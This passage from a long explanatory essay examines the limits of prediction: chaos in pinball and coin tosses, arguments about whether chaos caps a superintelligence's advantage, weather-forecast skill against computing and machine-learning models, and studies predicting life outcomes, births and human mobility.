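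They also argue that quantum effects lie behind everyday uncertainty. In air and water, quantum uncertainty is large enough to affect which molecules collide next almost immediately. They trace the uncertainty of a coin toss to molecules in the tosser's nerves. The timing of a nerve signal varies by about a millisecond, which they estimate changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to decide the result. They make many simplifications and claim only that the argument is plausible. If it is right, nobody could predict the toss before the signal is sent. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the LessWrong copy of Heninger's essay, points out that a robot with a high-speed camera can predict a coin already in the air. So even if uncertainty about a toss is irreducible beforehand, it can be reduced once the coin is in the air.

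### From unpredictable bounces to a ceiling on ability

AI Impacts uses such cases to argue that some abilities have provable ceilings. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written mainly by Heninger and Aysja Johnson, compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do much better. It could play chess much better than people, as computers have shown since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so greater intelligence again brings little advantage, this time because the task is too hard.

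Many skills depend on predicting what will happen. Every forecaster starts with some error from the instruments, the theory, the calculation or outside disturbances, and quantum and thermal effects would leave some error even without these sources. In a chaotic system, that error grows until it affects things people can see. After that, no forecaster, however intelligent, can predict the details, so there is a limit to how good anyone can get at a skill that depends on predicting them.

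For a system as simple as Heninger's pinball, everything up to the last step is sound. The last step is weaker, because a player may not need the details. Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps, avoiding the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. A reviewer of the LessWrong copy accepts his mathematics but rejects what he infers from it, quoting the writer Gwern's claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. So there is a ceiling on predicting the bounces, but it tells us little about the highest possible score. (Whether a player can go further and steer the chaos is a separate question.)

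### What stays predictable

A forecaster may know a good deal about a chaotic system even when its path is unpredictable. Heninger's ball never loses speed, so its speed after a million bounces is as certain as after one. Physicists call such a quantity conserved. A forecaster can also know which states a system visits and how often. In the multiply-by-4 example, the number always stays between 0 and 1, and from almost any starting point it visits parts of equal size equally often. Its long-run average is therefore 0.5, and it spends a quarter of its time below 0.25.

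This gives a 25% chance that the number will be below 0.25 at step 1,000. That forecast is well calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.1875, but it is only the base rate. A superintelligence could do no better without extraordinarily precise knowledge of the starting number.

Computers can often calculate such statistics even though rounding errors soon make the computed path diverge from the true one. Boffetta and colleagues explain that, for one class of chaotic systems, mathematicians have proved that the computed path stays close to a path the system could actually take, though not the one the forecaster meant to follow. For these systems, the averages and ranges in an accurate simulation are therefore reliable.

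Statistical forecasts can fail too. Boffetta and colleagues change the multiply-by-4 rule only in a window covering a twelfth of the range, and the number then settles at two thirds from almost every starting point. A forecaster using the original rule would still give a 25% chance of a number below 0.25 when the true chance was almost zero. With a small enough window, the number can behave chaotically for any length of time before it settles, so even a long record might give no warning. Boffetta and colleagues chose this case to show that a small change can have a dramatic effect, and typical small changes should not do this.

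AI Impacts mentions two kinds of chaos that are harder to predict. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts. Some regularities may still remain, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy among large and small swirls. AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

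### Where ability makes the most difference

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence matters more for short-term goals than for long-term ones. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. In their view, a superintelligence running a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers.

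AI Impacts argues that long-range forecasting takes no less skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and use well, but that additional intelligence helps less. Heninger similarly argues that two forecasters of unequal ability differ most at middle horizons. Both succeed at short range because the task is easy, and both fail at long range because little can be predicted.

Pinball shows the effect. Suppose one forecaster knows the ball's starting position to within a micrometre, and another knows it 10,000 times more precisely, to within the width of an atom. Each predicts which of the other two disks the ball will hit next, and the base rate is 50%. For simplicity, assume that the ball never escapes and that the chance of being wrong rises in proportion to the error in the ball's position, from zero to 50% when that error reaches 2 cm. The expected Brier scores are as follows:

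| Bounces ahead | Less precise forecaster | More precise forecaster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.238 | 0.000 | 0.238 |
| 8 | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.226 |
| 12 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

Tests at only 2 and 12 bounces would make these two forecasters look about equally good, but at 8 bounces the more precise one is nearly perfect and the other is guessing. Its horizon is longer by ln(10,000)/λ, or 5.7 bounces. In a system with a smaller Lyapunov exponent, the same advantage in precision would extend the horizon further.

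The example compares instruments rather than intelligence, so a more intelligent forecaster would gain the same advantage only by building better instruments or finding a more accurate theory. But it suggests a way to test the comparison with pets. Predicting how a cat will respond to an opened tin is so easy, and predicting which cushion it will choose next month so hard, that neither is likely to reveal much difference between forecasters.

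### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics object that a careless version of the argument would also show that people cannot outdo animals. Chaos is common, makes detailed plans fail, and affects people as much as it would affect a superintelligence. Neither a dog nor a physicist can predict the thirtieth bounce of a pinball. But only the physicist can predict an eclipse, because people discovered the regularity that eclipses follow.

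Concluding that a superintelligence would gain little over people also requires assuming that people have already found most of the world's useful regularities. Chaos theory provides no evidence for that assumption. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of AI Impacts' essay makes the related point that a mind can be far above people without being omniscient, and gives the example of an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually able humans, each running at 100 times human speed.

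Although Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits prediction, they doubt that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. They also warn that chaos is hard to prove in systems with many variables, and that engineers can sometimes remove it or make it irrelevant.

A chaotic system can also be predictable on the timescales that matter. The slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks small errors in its motion would take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably, and probably tens of millions. Chaos in the mantle therefore doesn't limit forecasts for the coming century. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, including the difficulty of measuring what is happening inside a fault. Chaos limits weather forecasts much sooner, within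 days.

### Are brains and societies chaotic?

The argument applies to human behaviour only if there is chaos in people. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports both chaotic and regular behaviour at every scale from molecules to societies, sometimes in the same tissue. For example, when a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds the same way to each flash. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeats every two flashes, and above 12, every four. Above 15, the response becomes chaotic, and people describe the light as flickering.

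The evidence for the whole brain is less clear. Some researchers find chaos in recordings of its normal electrical activity, while others think certain kinds of noise could produce the same readings. The clearest case is an epileptic seizure, during which an error in measuring the brain's state doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Measuring ten times more precisely would therefore extend the forecast by only 1 to 1.7 seconds.

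AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is behaving chaotically, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second. This limits predictions of what the neurons do, but someone whose neurons fire unpredictably may still catch the same train every morning. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance, and associates it with brain activity that is not chaotic or whose statistics are stable.

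For societies, the evidence is weaker still. Traffic can behave like a fluid, and its flow can vary chaotically. Some researchers have reported chaos in financial markets, but markets have so many variables that chaos is hard to distinguish from noise. AI Impacts prefers a different explanation for why markets are hard to predict, which is that traders who discover a pattern profit from it until it disappears. It leaves to historians the broader question of whether one person's actions can change the course of history. Nobody has calculated a Lyapunov exponent that would give a prediction horizon for a society, as Heninger's calculation does for pinball, so the horizon for human affairs has to be estimated from the record of actual forecasts.

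### Limits from computation

Chaos limits forecasters who do not know the starting state exactly. Even a forecaster who knows everything relevant may still be unable to compute the answer in time. Albrecht and Phillips discuss bets on the millionth digit of π, which involve no measurement. Somebody without a computer can do no better than give each digit a 10% chance, while somebody with one can be certain. More ability removes the uncertainty completely here, but not for the pinball's later bounces.

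There may be no shortcut for predicting some systems. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes the equivalent of a million steps of computation. Astronomers do have a shortcut for eclipses, because equations give the positions of the Sun and Moon directly to a good approximation. Irreducibility is a different limit from chaos because it can affect a forecaster who knows the rules and the starting state perfectly. But it concerns the exact state, and some broad features may still be easy to predict. A forecaster can also find the exact state in time with a computer that carries out the steps faster than the system does. The limit is most serious when the system is itself a computer as fast as the forecaster's.

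*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines chaos with limits from mathematical logic. It describes an agent that reasons by fixed, consistent rules powerful enough for arithmetic, and that predicts a chaotic world from measurements of finite precision. The agent's forecasts fail after a time given by essentially the same horizon formula as above. Ganguly also claims that no such agent can compute its own prediction horizon for every possible chaotic world.

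The reasoning is that the agent would have to check its forecasts for every starting state and every length of time. If its model of the world includes the agent itself, it would also have to check its own reasoning. Ganguly compares this with two results. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

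Ganguly calls the argument a structural limitation, not a complete proof, and the paper does not show that bounding a forecast's error requires an agent to prove its own consistency. Even if the claim is true, it applies only to a method that works for every possible world. An agent could still calculate its horizon in a particular world, as Heninger did for pinball, or estimate it by scoring its past forecasts. The limitation would affect how well a forecaster can know its own limits, but it would not make any individual forecast less accurate.

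Boffetta and colleagues avoid the problem of self-prediction by assuming that the forecaster observes the system from outside, which is true for pinballs but may not be for people. If someone is determined to do the opposite of whatever a forecaster announces, no amount of intelligence or computing power will make the announced forecast correct, although a forecast of the same choice could still be right if it were kept secret from that person.

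## How much have computing and data improved weather forecasts?

Weather is chaotic, but forecasters observe it from outside, know the physical laws behind it and find out every day how accurate their forecasts were. Their computers and instruments have improved greatly since the 1950s. Weather is therefore probably the best-measured case of how growing resources affect prediction.

### From observations to a forecast

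At the start of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the laws of physics to calculate future weather from present weather. They had no computers and few routine observations. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) explains how forecasting centres now do it. The figures below are from about 2015.

1. **Observations.** Satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft supply roughly 10 million usable measurements a day.
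2. **Analysis.** These measurements leave gaps, so a computer starts from an earlier short-range forecast and adjusts it to fit the new observations as well as possible. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the atmosphere's current state.
3. **Model run.** A program divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations for air, heat and moisture to work out what each box will be like a few minutes later, then repeats. The most detailed global model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had boxes 16 km wide and took 1,440 ten-minute steps to reach day ten. It estimated the average effect of anything smaller than a box, such as a small cloud.
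4. **Ensemble.** The centre also runs a coarser model 50 times from slightly different starting states, with small changes to the model's physics. If it rains in 35 of the 50 runs, the simplest forecast is a 70% chance of rain.

Forecasters use the ensemble to deal with chaos. They can't remove the error in the analysis, so they check how far the runs spread apart to see how much it matters on a given day.

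### One more day each decade

Meteorologists often score a forecast by how well it predicts departures from normal in the air pressure pattern about 5 km up. A correlation of at least 60% between the forecast and actual departures counts as useful. On this measure, Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), one-week forecasts had become about as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980.

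Over the same period, forecasters' computing power grew about a hundredfold per decade. Four extra days of useful forecast therefore came with about 100 million times as much computing power.

Computing alone did not produce those four days. Bauer and colleagues say it is hard to separate the contributions of models, observations and methods of analysis, because each makes the others more useful. Still, forecasts for the two hemispheres show how much observations matter. Southern forecasts used to be clearly worse than northern ones, although the same global models covered both. The gap almost closed after 1999, when forecasters learned to make better use of satellite data.

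The other evidence is a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014. Researchers traced much of the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to what had happened, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. They could do this only afterwards, but it shows that missing data on one side of the world can spoil a forecast on the other within a week.

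### What ten times the computing achieves

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to measure the effect of computing directly, using records from the US weather agency, NOAA. NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The agency's average error in predicting maximum and minimum temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

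They then fitted a separate straight line for each number of days ahead, relating the error to the logarithm of computing power. The last column below shows the errors these lines give, all at the level of computing power where the three-day error is 3.0°F.

| Days ahead | Fall in error from ten times the computing | Share of the variation in error explained | Error at the same level of computing |
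|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33°F | 94% | 3.0°F |
| 4 | 0.35°F | 90% | 3.4°F |
| 5 | 0.33°F | 92% | 3.9°F |
| 6 | 0.36°F | 76% | 4.5°F |
| 7 | 0.30°F | 73% | 5.0°F |

Each tenfold increase in computing reduces the forecast error by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit at every range. If that trend continued, halving the three-day error again, from 3.0°F to 1.5°F, would take more than 30,000 times as much computing.

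Looking one day further ahead adds about half a degree of error, so forecasting a day further with the same accuracy takes roughly 30 times the computing. The ECMWF record suggests 100 times. The two calculations use different measures of accuracy, but in both, each extra day multiplies the computing needed.

Both probably overstate computing's contribution. Satellites, theory and computers all improved over the same decades, so when a regression includes only computing, its estimated effect also includes the effects of the other two. Thompson and colleagues accept that such data would not normally show cause and effect. They rely instead on experiments by forecasters, who might, for example, let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves. These experiments show that extra computing helps, but not that it accounts for 94% of the progress.

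### Why finer detail adds less and less time

The usual estimate is that detailed weather forecasts can reach at most about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days.

If errors of every size doubled every five days, halving the error in the initial analysis would always extend the forecast by another five days, so the doubling time alone would not set an absolute limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who founded modern chaos theory, saw a reason why these gains would stop. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that some fluids obey fixed laws but no observer could distinguish them from systems that do not.

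He argued that errors spread from small weather features to larger ones, such as from a gust of wind to the storm around it, and then to the surrounding weather system. Errors spread faster at small sizes because small features change faster than large ones. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* gives a version of this argument in which each halving of size multiplies the time an error takes to spread to the next size up by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

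Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes five days to spread from features half the size of the largest weather systems to those systems themselves. It then takes 3.15 days to spread from quarter-size features to half-size ones, 1.98 days for the step below that, and so on. Forecasters who measure finer features perfectly gain the time that errors would need to climb from the sizes they still can't measure:

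| Times forecasters have halved the smallest feature they measure | Horizon in days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 13.4 |
| No limit | 13.5 |

The first halving adds five days to the forecast range and the tenth adds less than two hours, yet Thompson and colleagues estimate that each halving of a model's box size takes eight times as much computation. Anyone who could already forecast 12.7 days ahead could gain at most 0.8 of a day more, even with sensors in every cubic centimetre of air. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) similarly concludes that, in real models, boxes of 1 km or less would extend the range of large-scale forecasts very little.

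Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory guarantees the eventual loss of predictability but does not establish how quickly it happens. Most estimates come from running a model from two similar starting states and measuring how quickly the runs diverge, so they depend on the model. The estimates collected in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) range from 7 to 15 days. More recent simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

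Critics also dispute Lorenz's mechanism. The main objection, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a pattern of turbulence that does not fit them. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large features, rather than in the smallest ones, may often limit regional weather forecasts. If so, better measurement of large features could still improve forecasts considerably.

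The two-week limit applies only to detailed forecasts. Bauer and colleagues estimate that small-scale events can be predicted hours to days ahead, severe weather one to two weeks ahead, large-scale patterns about a month ahead, and departures from normal in the global circulation about a season ahead. Forecasters can already predict sea temperatures linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, three to four months ahead. The ocean changes slowly and influences the air above it, so its current state remains useful for forecasting after the details of today's weather no longer are.

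### Forecasting without the equations

Since about 2022, researchers have built weather models that learn from past weather instead of solving the physical equations. A neural network takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state about 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures for forecasts of up to two weeks, and use orders of magnitude less computing. Leading forecasting centres have begun to use them routinely.

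Few meteorologists expected models to forecast well from past data alone. Lorenz doubted it was possible, and one estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of data. The new models use about 40 years. The old estimate applied only to searching the records for a day almost identical to today, though people took it as a limit on any method of forecasting from past data. A neural network learns how weather changes from one day to the next, and can apply what it learns from one region to another.

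Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that the models succeed partly because their training data leave out small, fast features. The networks learn the average effect of those features on large weather systems, but do not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. The researchers tested this with Pangu-Weather, four networks from the Chinese company Huawei that predict in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour network's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the one-hour network. The one-hour network also has to reuse its own output 24 times as often, so accumulated mistakes may explain part of the difference. In a much simpler simulated system, networks trained on every detail predicted the large features about seven times worse than networks trained on the large features alone.

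The models still need data. Their 40 years of training data are a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Each forecast also starts from an estimate of current weather, which is usually produced in the same way. Because the models learn from past weather, they do badly on extremes with no precedent in the record, which are often the events people most want to know about.

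AI weather models have also reduced the computing needed for forecasts, but they have not extended the forecasts' range much. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as excellent up to about 15 days. When the team ran nine leading models for a simulated year, some runs produced impossible values, some drifted away from a realistic climate and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

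Researchers have improved some longer-range forecasts by predicting only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. A model trained to do this in *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) was about as good as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble overall, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) addresses the shortage of data by using one AI weather model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather, then training a second model on it. The second model's forecasts improved as the artificial record grew and, after adjustment to real conditions, were roughly as good as those of ECMWF's long-range system. In controlled tests, the second model nearly matched the one that generated its data, which suggests that artificial weather helps a network use what the first model already contains more than it adds new knowledge of the atmosphere.

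### A better start, found afterwards

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's learned weather model, to test the two-week limit. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, a year outside the model's training data. They compared each forecast with the actual weather and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would have altered the error. They then adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and ran the forecast again, repeating this hundreds of times while gradually lengthening the forecast.

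The average squared error at ten days fell by 86%, and each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. In a subset of 61 cases optimised over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and the forecasts remained detectably better than the originals until day 33. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the errors that analyses normally contain.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because their starting states were corrected using the weather that followed. In the multiply-by-4 example, a forecaster who measured 0.1234 and later learned the true sixth number could work backwards, find that 0.1235 fits, and "predict" all six steps correctly. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such starting states in real time remains an open question.

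The experiment could still be evidence about the two-week limit. If small, unmeasured motions destroyed all large-scale predictability within two weeks, it is hard to see how a coarse model could follow the real atmosphere for four weeks from any realistic starting state. Vonich and Hakim suggested that errors in small features may affect large ones only weakly. However, the evidence is weaker if the altered starting state is no closer to the truth, and it might just contain errors that cancel GraphCast's own.

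They checked by giving the altered starting states to Pangu-Weather. Its error fell most at four days ahead, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather can't use all the information in GraphCast's starting state, which explains some of the difference, but much of the improvement was evidently specific to GraphCast.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then used hindsight to adjust the model instead of the starting state. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state in the same 36 cases. Changing 1,536 numbers, about 0.004% of the network, cut the error on day ten by 71%. When the outcome is already known, almost any adjustment seems to work, so a smaller error is little evidence of whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

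In another test, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's gain from the new starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the correction therefore looks real, although the two models were trained on the same reanalysis and may share its mistakes. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer limit. The two-week limit has not been disproved, but it is less certain than its fame suggests, at least for large weather patterns.

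### Why people may be harder to forecast than air

Steady gains in weather forecasting have required exponentially growing resources, and theory predicts that resources will have to grow even faster to sustain those gains near the limit. If forecasts are now useful for a little over nine days and the limit outside the tropics is about 15 to 17, even a perfect forecaster of daily weather would gain only six to eight days. A superintelligence might reach that limit much sooner than people will, or with far fewer computers, and it might find slow patterns at longer range that people have missed.

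Forecasters of human affairs lack several advantages that weather forecasters have. Physicists had the equations for moving air before anyone had a computer to solve them, but nobody has equations of comparable accuracy for an election or a marriage, and nobody measures the state of a society 10 million times a day. Bauer and colleagues also consider it a fundamental advantage that meteorologists can check their forecasts daily and all over the world, so they soon learn which changes to a model help. A forecaster of coups might wait years for enough cases to tell skill from luck. Unlike a rain forecast, a forecast about people can also change the outcome, because they can read it and act on it.

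People are in some ways easier to predict than the weather, because they have habits, appointments and jobs. A meteorologist can say little about the weather on a Tuesday three months away beyond what is usual for that time of year, but anyone with the school timetable can look up where a particular teacher should be at ten o'clock that morning.

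## How predictable are human lives and societies?

People mostly want forecasts about things that aren't scheduled, such as whether a child will do well at school, a family will lose its home or a couple will have a baby. Sociologists have tested how well anyone can predict such outcomes from years of records, and the predictions have mostly been poor. Other researchers have found a lot of regularity in where people go and what they choose. Both findings can be right because the two groups of researchers measured different things.

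### Six outcomes and 160 teams

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, run by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues and reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, and also visited homes, tested the children and surveyed teachers. This gave 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

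The study had also collected data at age 15 but had not yet released them. The organisers picked six outcomes from these data: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken job training. They gave competitors the outcomes for half the families and asked them to predict the rest. This is easier than true forecasting, because competitors could learn from other children who had already reached 15. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

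The organisers scored entries by R², the proportion by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for every family. A perfect model scores 1, and one that only matches the average scores 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average is the base rate and the mean squared error is the Brier score. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

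An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about a tenth, since 80% of the squared error remains and the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. The Brier score can make a weak forecast look good when the event is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that about 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Someone who gives every family a 6% chance scores 0.056, and an R² of 0.05 would improve that to 0.054. Both scores look excellent beside the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but neither forecaster can pick out the families who will lose their homes. Salganik and colleagues found that the errors were small for families who avoided eviction and large for those who were evicted.

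The organisers also built a simple model with four predictors: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when her child was born, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was 9. The best entries did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse. The teams used very different methods, yet for every outcome the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. The choice of method therefore mattered little, though all the teams had to use the same data.

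Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected model did no better than the average. They also compared each selected model with one that used a single predictor, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. The most predictable outcomes included these:

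| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the selected model | R² with one predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's measured height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Most of these things change slowly, so a forecaster can do well by finding out how they stood earlier. This is also true of height. The complex model predicted height far better than a simple model that used only the child's sex, but the simple model did just as well once the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9.

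Cantrell and colleagues also found that broad patterns were easier to predict than particulars, as with cats. The median R² was 0.06 for scales that combine several answers and 0.02 for other outcomes, probably because the quirks of individual answers partly cancel out. The difference is small. The researchers used standard methods on about 2,100 families, and newer methods may predict better.

### Why the predictions failed

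For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They chose many of these families because the child's grades had turned out much better or worse than the best model predicted.

Lundberg and colleagues split the prediction error into two parts. The first, irreducible error, arises because children whose recorded data are identical still get different grades, and no model restricted to those data can tell them apart. Better data would remove some of this error, so it is a broader category than irreducible uncertainty. The second, learning error, arises when a model misjudges the average grade of children with the same recorded data, usually because it has seen too few of them. The interviews suggest three causes.

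Some of the model's errors involved information missing from the survey. The model predicted an average grade of 3.04 out of 4 for a girl called Lola, but she got 3.75. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents had provided an address that let her attend a better school. The survey had not recorded this support. Another girl, Hennessey, got 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

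**There were too few cases for the number of variables.** If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, they could describe 2^12,942 different children, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and let them interact only in pairs, there would still be 500,500 effects to estimate from 2,121 families.

**Later events.** Bella's father died unexpectedly after the last survey used for prediction, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the one term whose grades were being predicted, he worked in the basement, often played video games, and earned a GPA of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

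Only the last of these causes comes close to irreducible uncertainty. Medical records might have shown that Bella's father was at risk, but when Charles was nine, nobody could have known which term he would spend in the basement. More data helps with the other two, though the remedies can conflict. Surveying more families reduces learning error but doesn't add the information the survey left out. Asking more questions adds some of that information, but the model then has more to learn from the same number of families.

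The interviews don't measure how much of the error each cause accounts for. Families can usually find a reason for a bad grade afterwards, and the researchers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts. When the Challenge results came out, Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. The interviews contain examples of both luck and missing variables.

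### Births and deaths in national registers

Government registers can solve the shortage of cases. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used the health and employment records of Denmark's six million inhabitants. They represented each life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a pay rise or a move, and trained a model called life2vec on these sequences, much as engineers train language models on text. They used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years.

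Simple accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that predicts everyone will live is nearly always right. The researchers instead used a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the outcome. Life2vec scored 0.41, about 11% better than the best alternative. The practical meaning of that score depends on how common death is in the group. If half the people died, a model could score 0.41 by being right about 70% of the time. If 1% died, it could score 0.41 by predicting 100 deaths among 10,000 people and being right about 42 of them.

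Savcisens and colleagues took this as evidence that detailed data make individual lives much more predictable than the Fragile Families Challenge had suggested. But predicting death within four years is a different task from predicting school grades six years ahead, and people who are about to die have often already seen doctors. A fairer test would compare how well life2vec and other methods predict an ordinary life event.

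Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, asked 147 researchers to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child, by birth or adoption, between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used survey data, and a smaller group also had access to registers covering the whole population. The organisers ranked the models by F1 score, which combines the share of new parents a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect model.

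| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | About 4 million | 987 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| New parents found by the best model | 64% | 66% |
| Positive predictions that came true | 55% | 91% |
| F1 score of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 score of a simple demographic model | 0.19 | 0.25 |

F1 scores tend to be higher when the event is more common, which favours the survey model. After the organisers equalised the share of new parents, the survey model had an F1 score of 0.63, still no worse than the register model. On the same group of people, the register model's squared error was 0.03 higher than the survey model's.

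The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they meant to have a child, and when. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted survey models beat it. On the register data, a version of life2vec and a language model trained on written life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional model built from decision trees. Adding more people beyond about 100,000 brought little improvement.

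Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well any model could predict births. They simulated a population in which everyone acted on a fixed intention, but chance determined whether conception occurred in a given month, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. A model given everyone's age, partnership status and intentions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 for a group like the survey's. Where the score fell in that range depended mainly on how many births resulted from failed contraception.

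The true ceiling could be higher than this estimate, because better biological measurements might reveal who will conceive quickly, or lower, because real people change their minds and separate. Still, the best survey model is well below the estimated range, so a better forecaster may be able to improve on it, particularly with better information.

### How regular is a person's week?

Forecasts of people seem much more accurate over an hour than over years. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), by the physicist Chaoming Song and colleagues, used three months of phone records from 45,000 people to estimate the entropy of each person's movements. Each call showed which phone mast the person was near. Entropy here measures how uncertain a person's next location is once you know the earlier ones, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

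They then used a result called Fano's inequality to convert the entropy into the highest possible success rate. If a person visits N places and the entropy is H bits, the limit Π satisfies

H = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the best guess will be right, and the last is the uncertainty about where the person is if that guess is wrong. If somebody visits 75 places and the entropy is 0.8 bits, Π is about 0.93, because 0.37 + 0.07 × 6.2 ≈ 0.80. Song and colleagues found that the limit clustered around 93% for people with very different travel habits.

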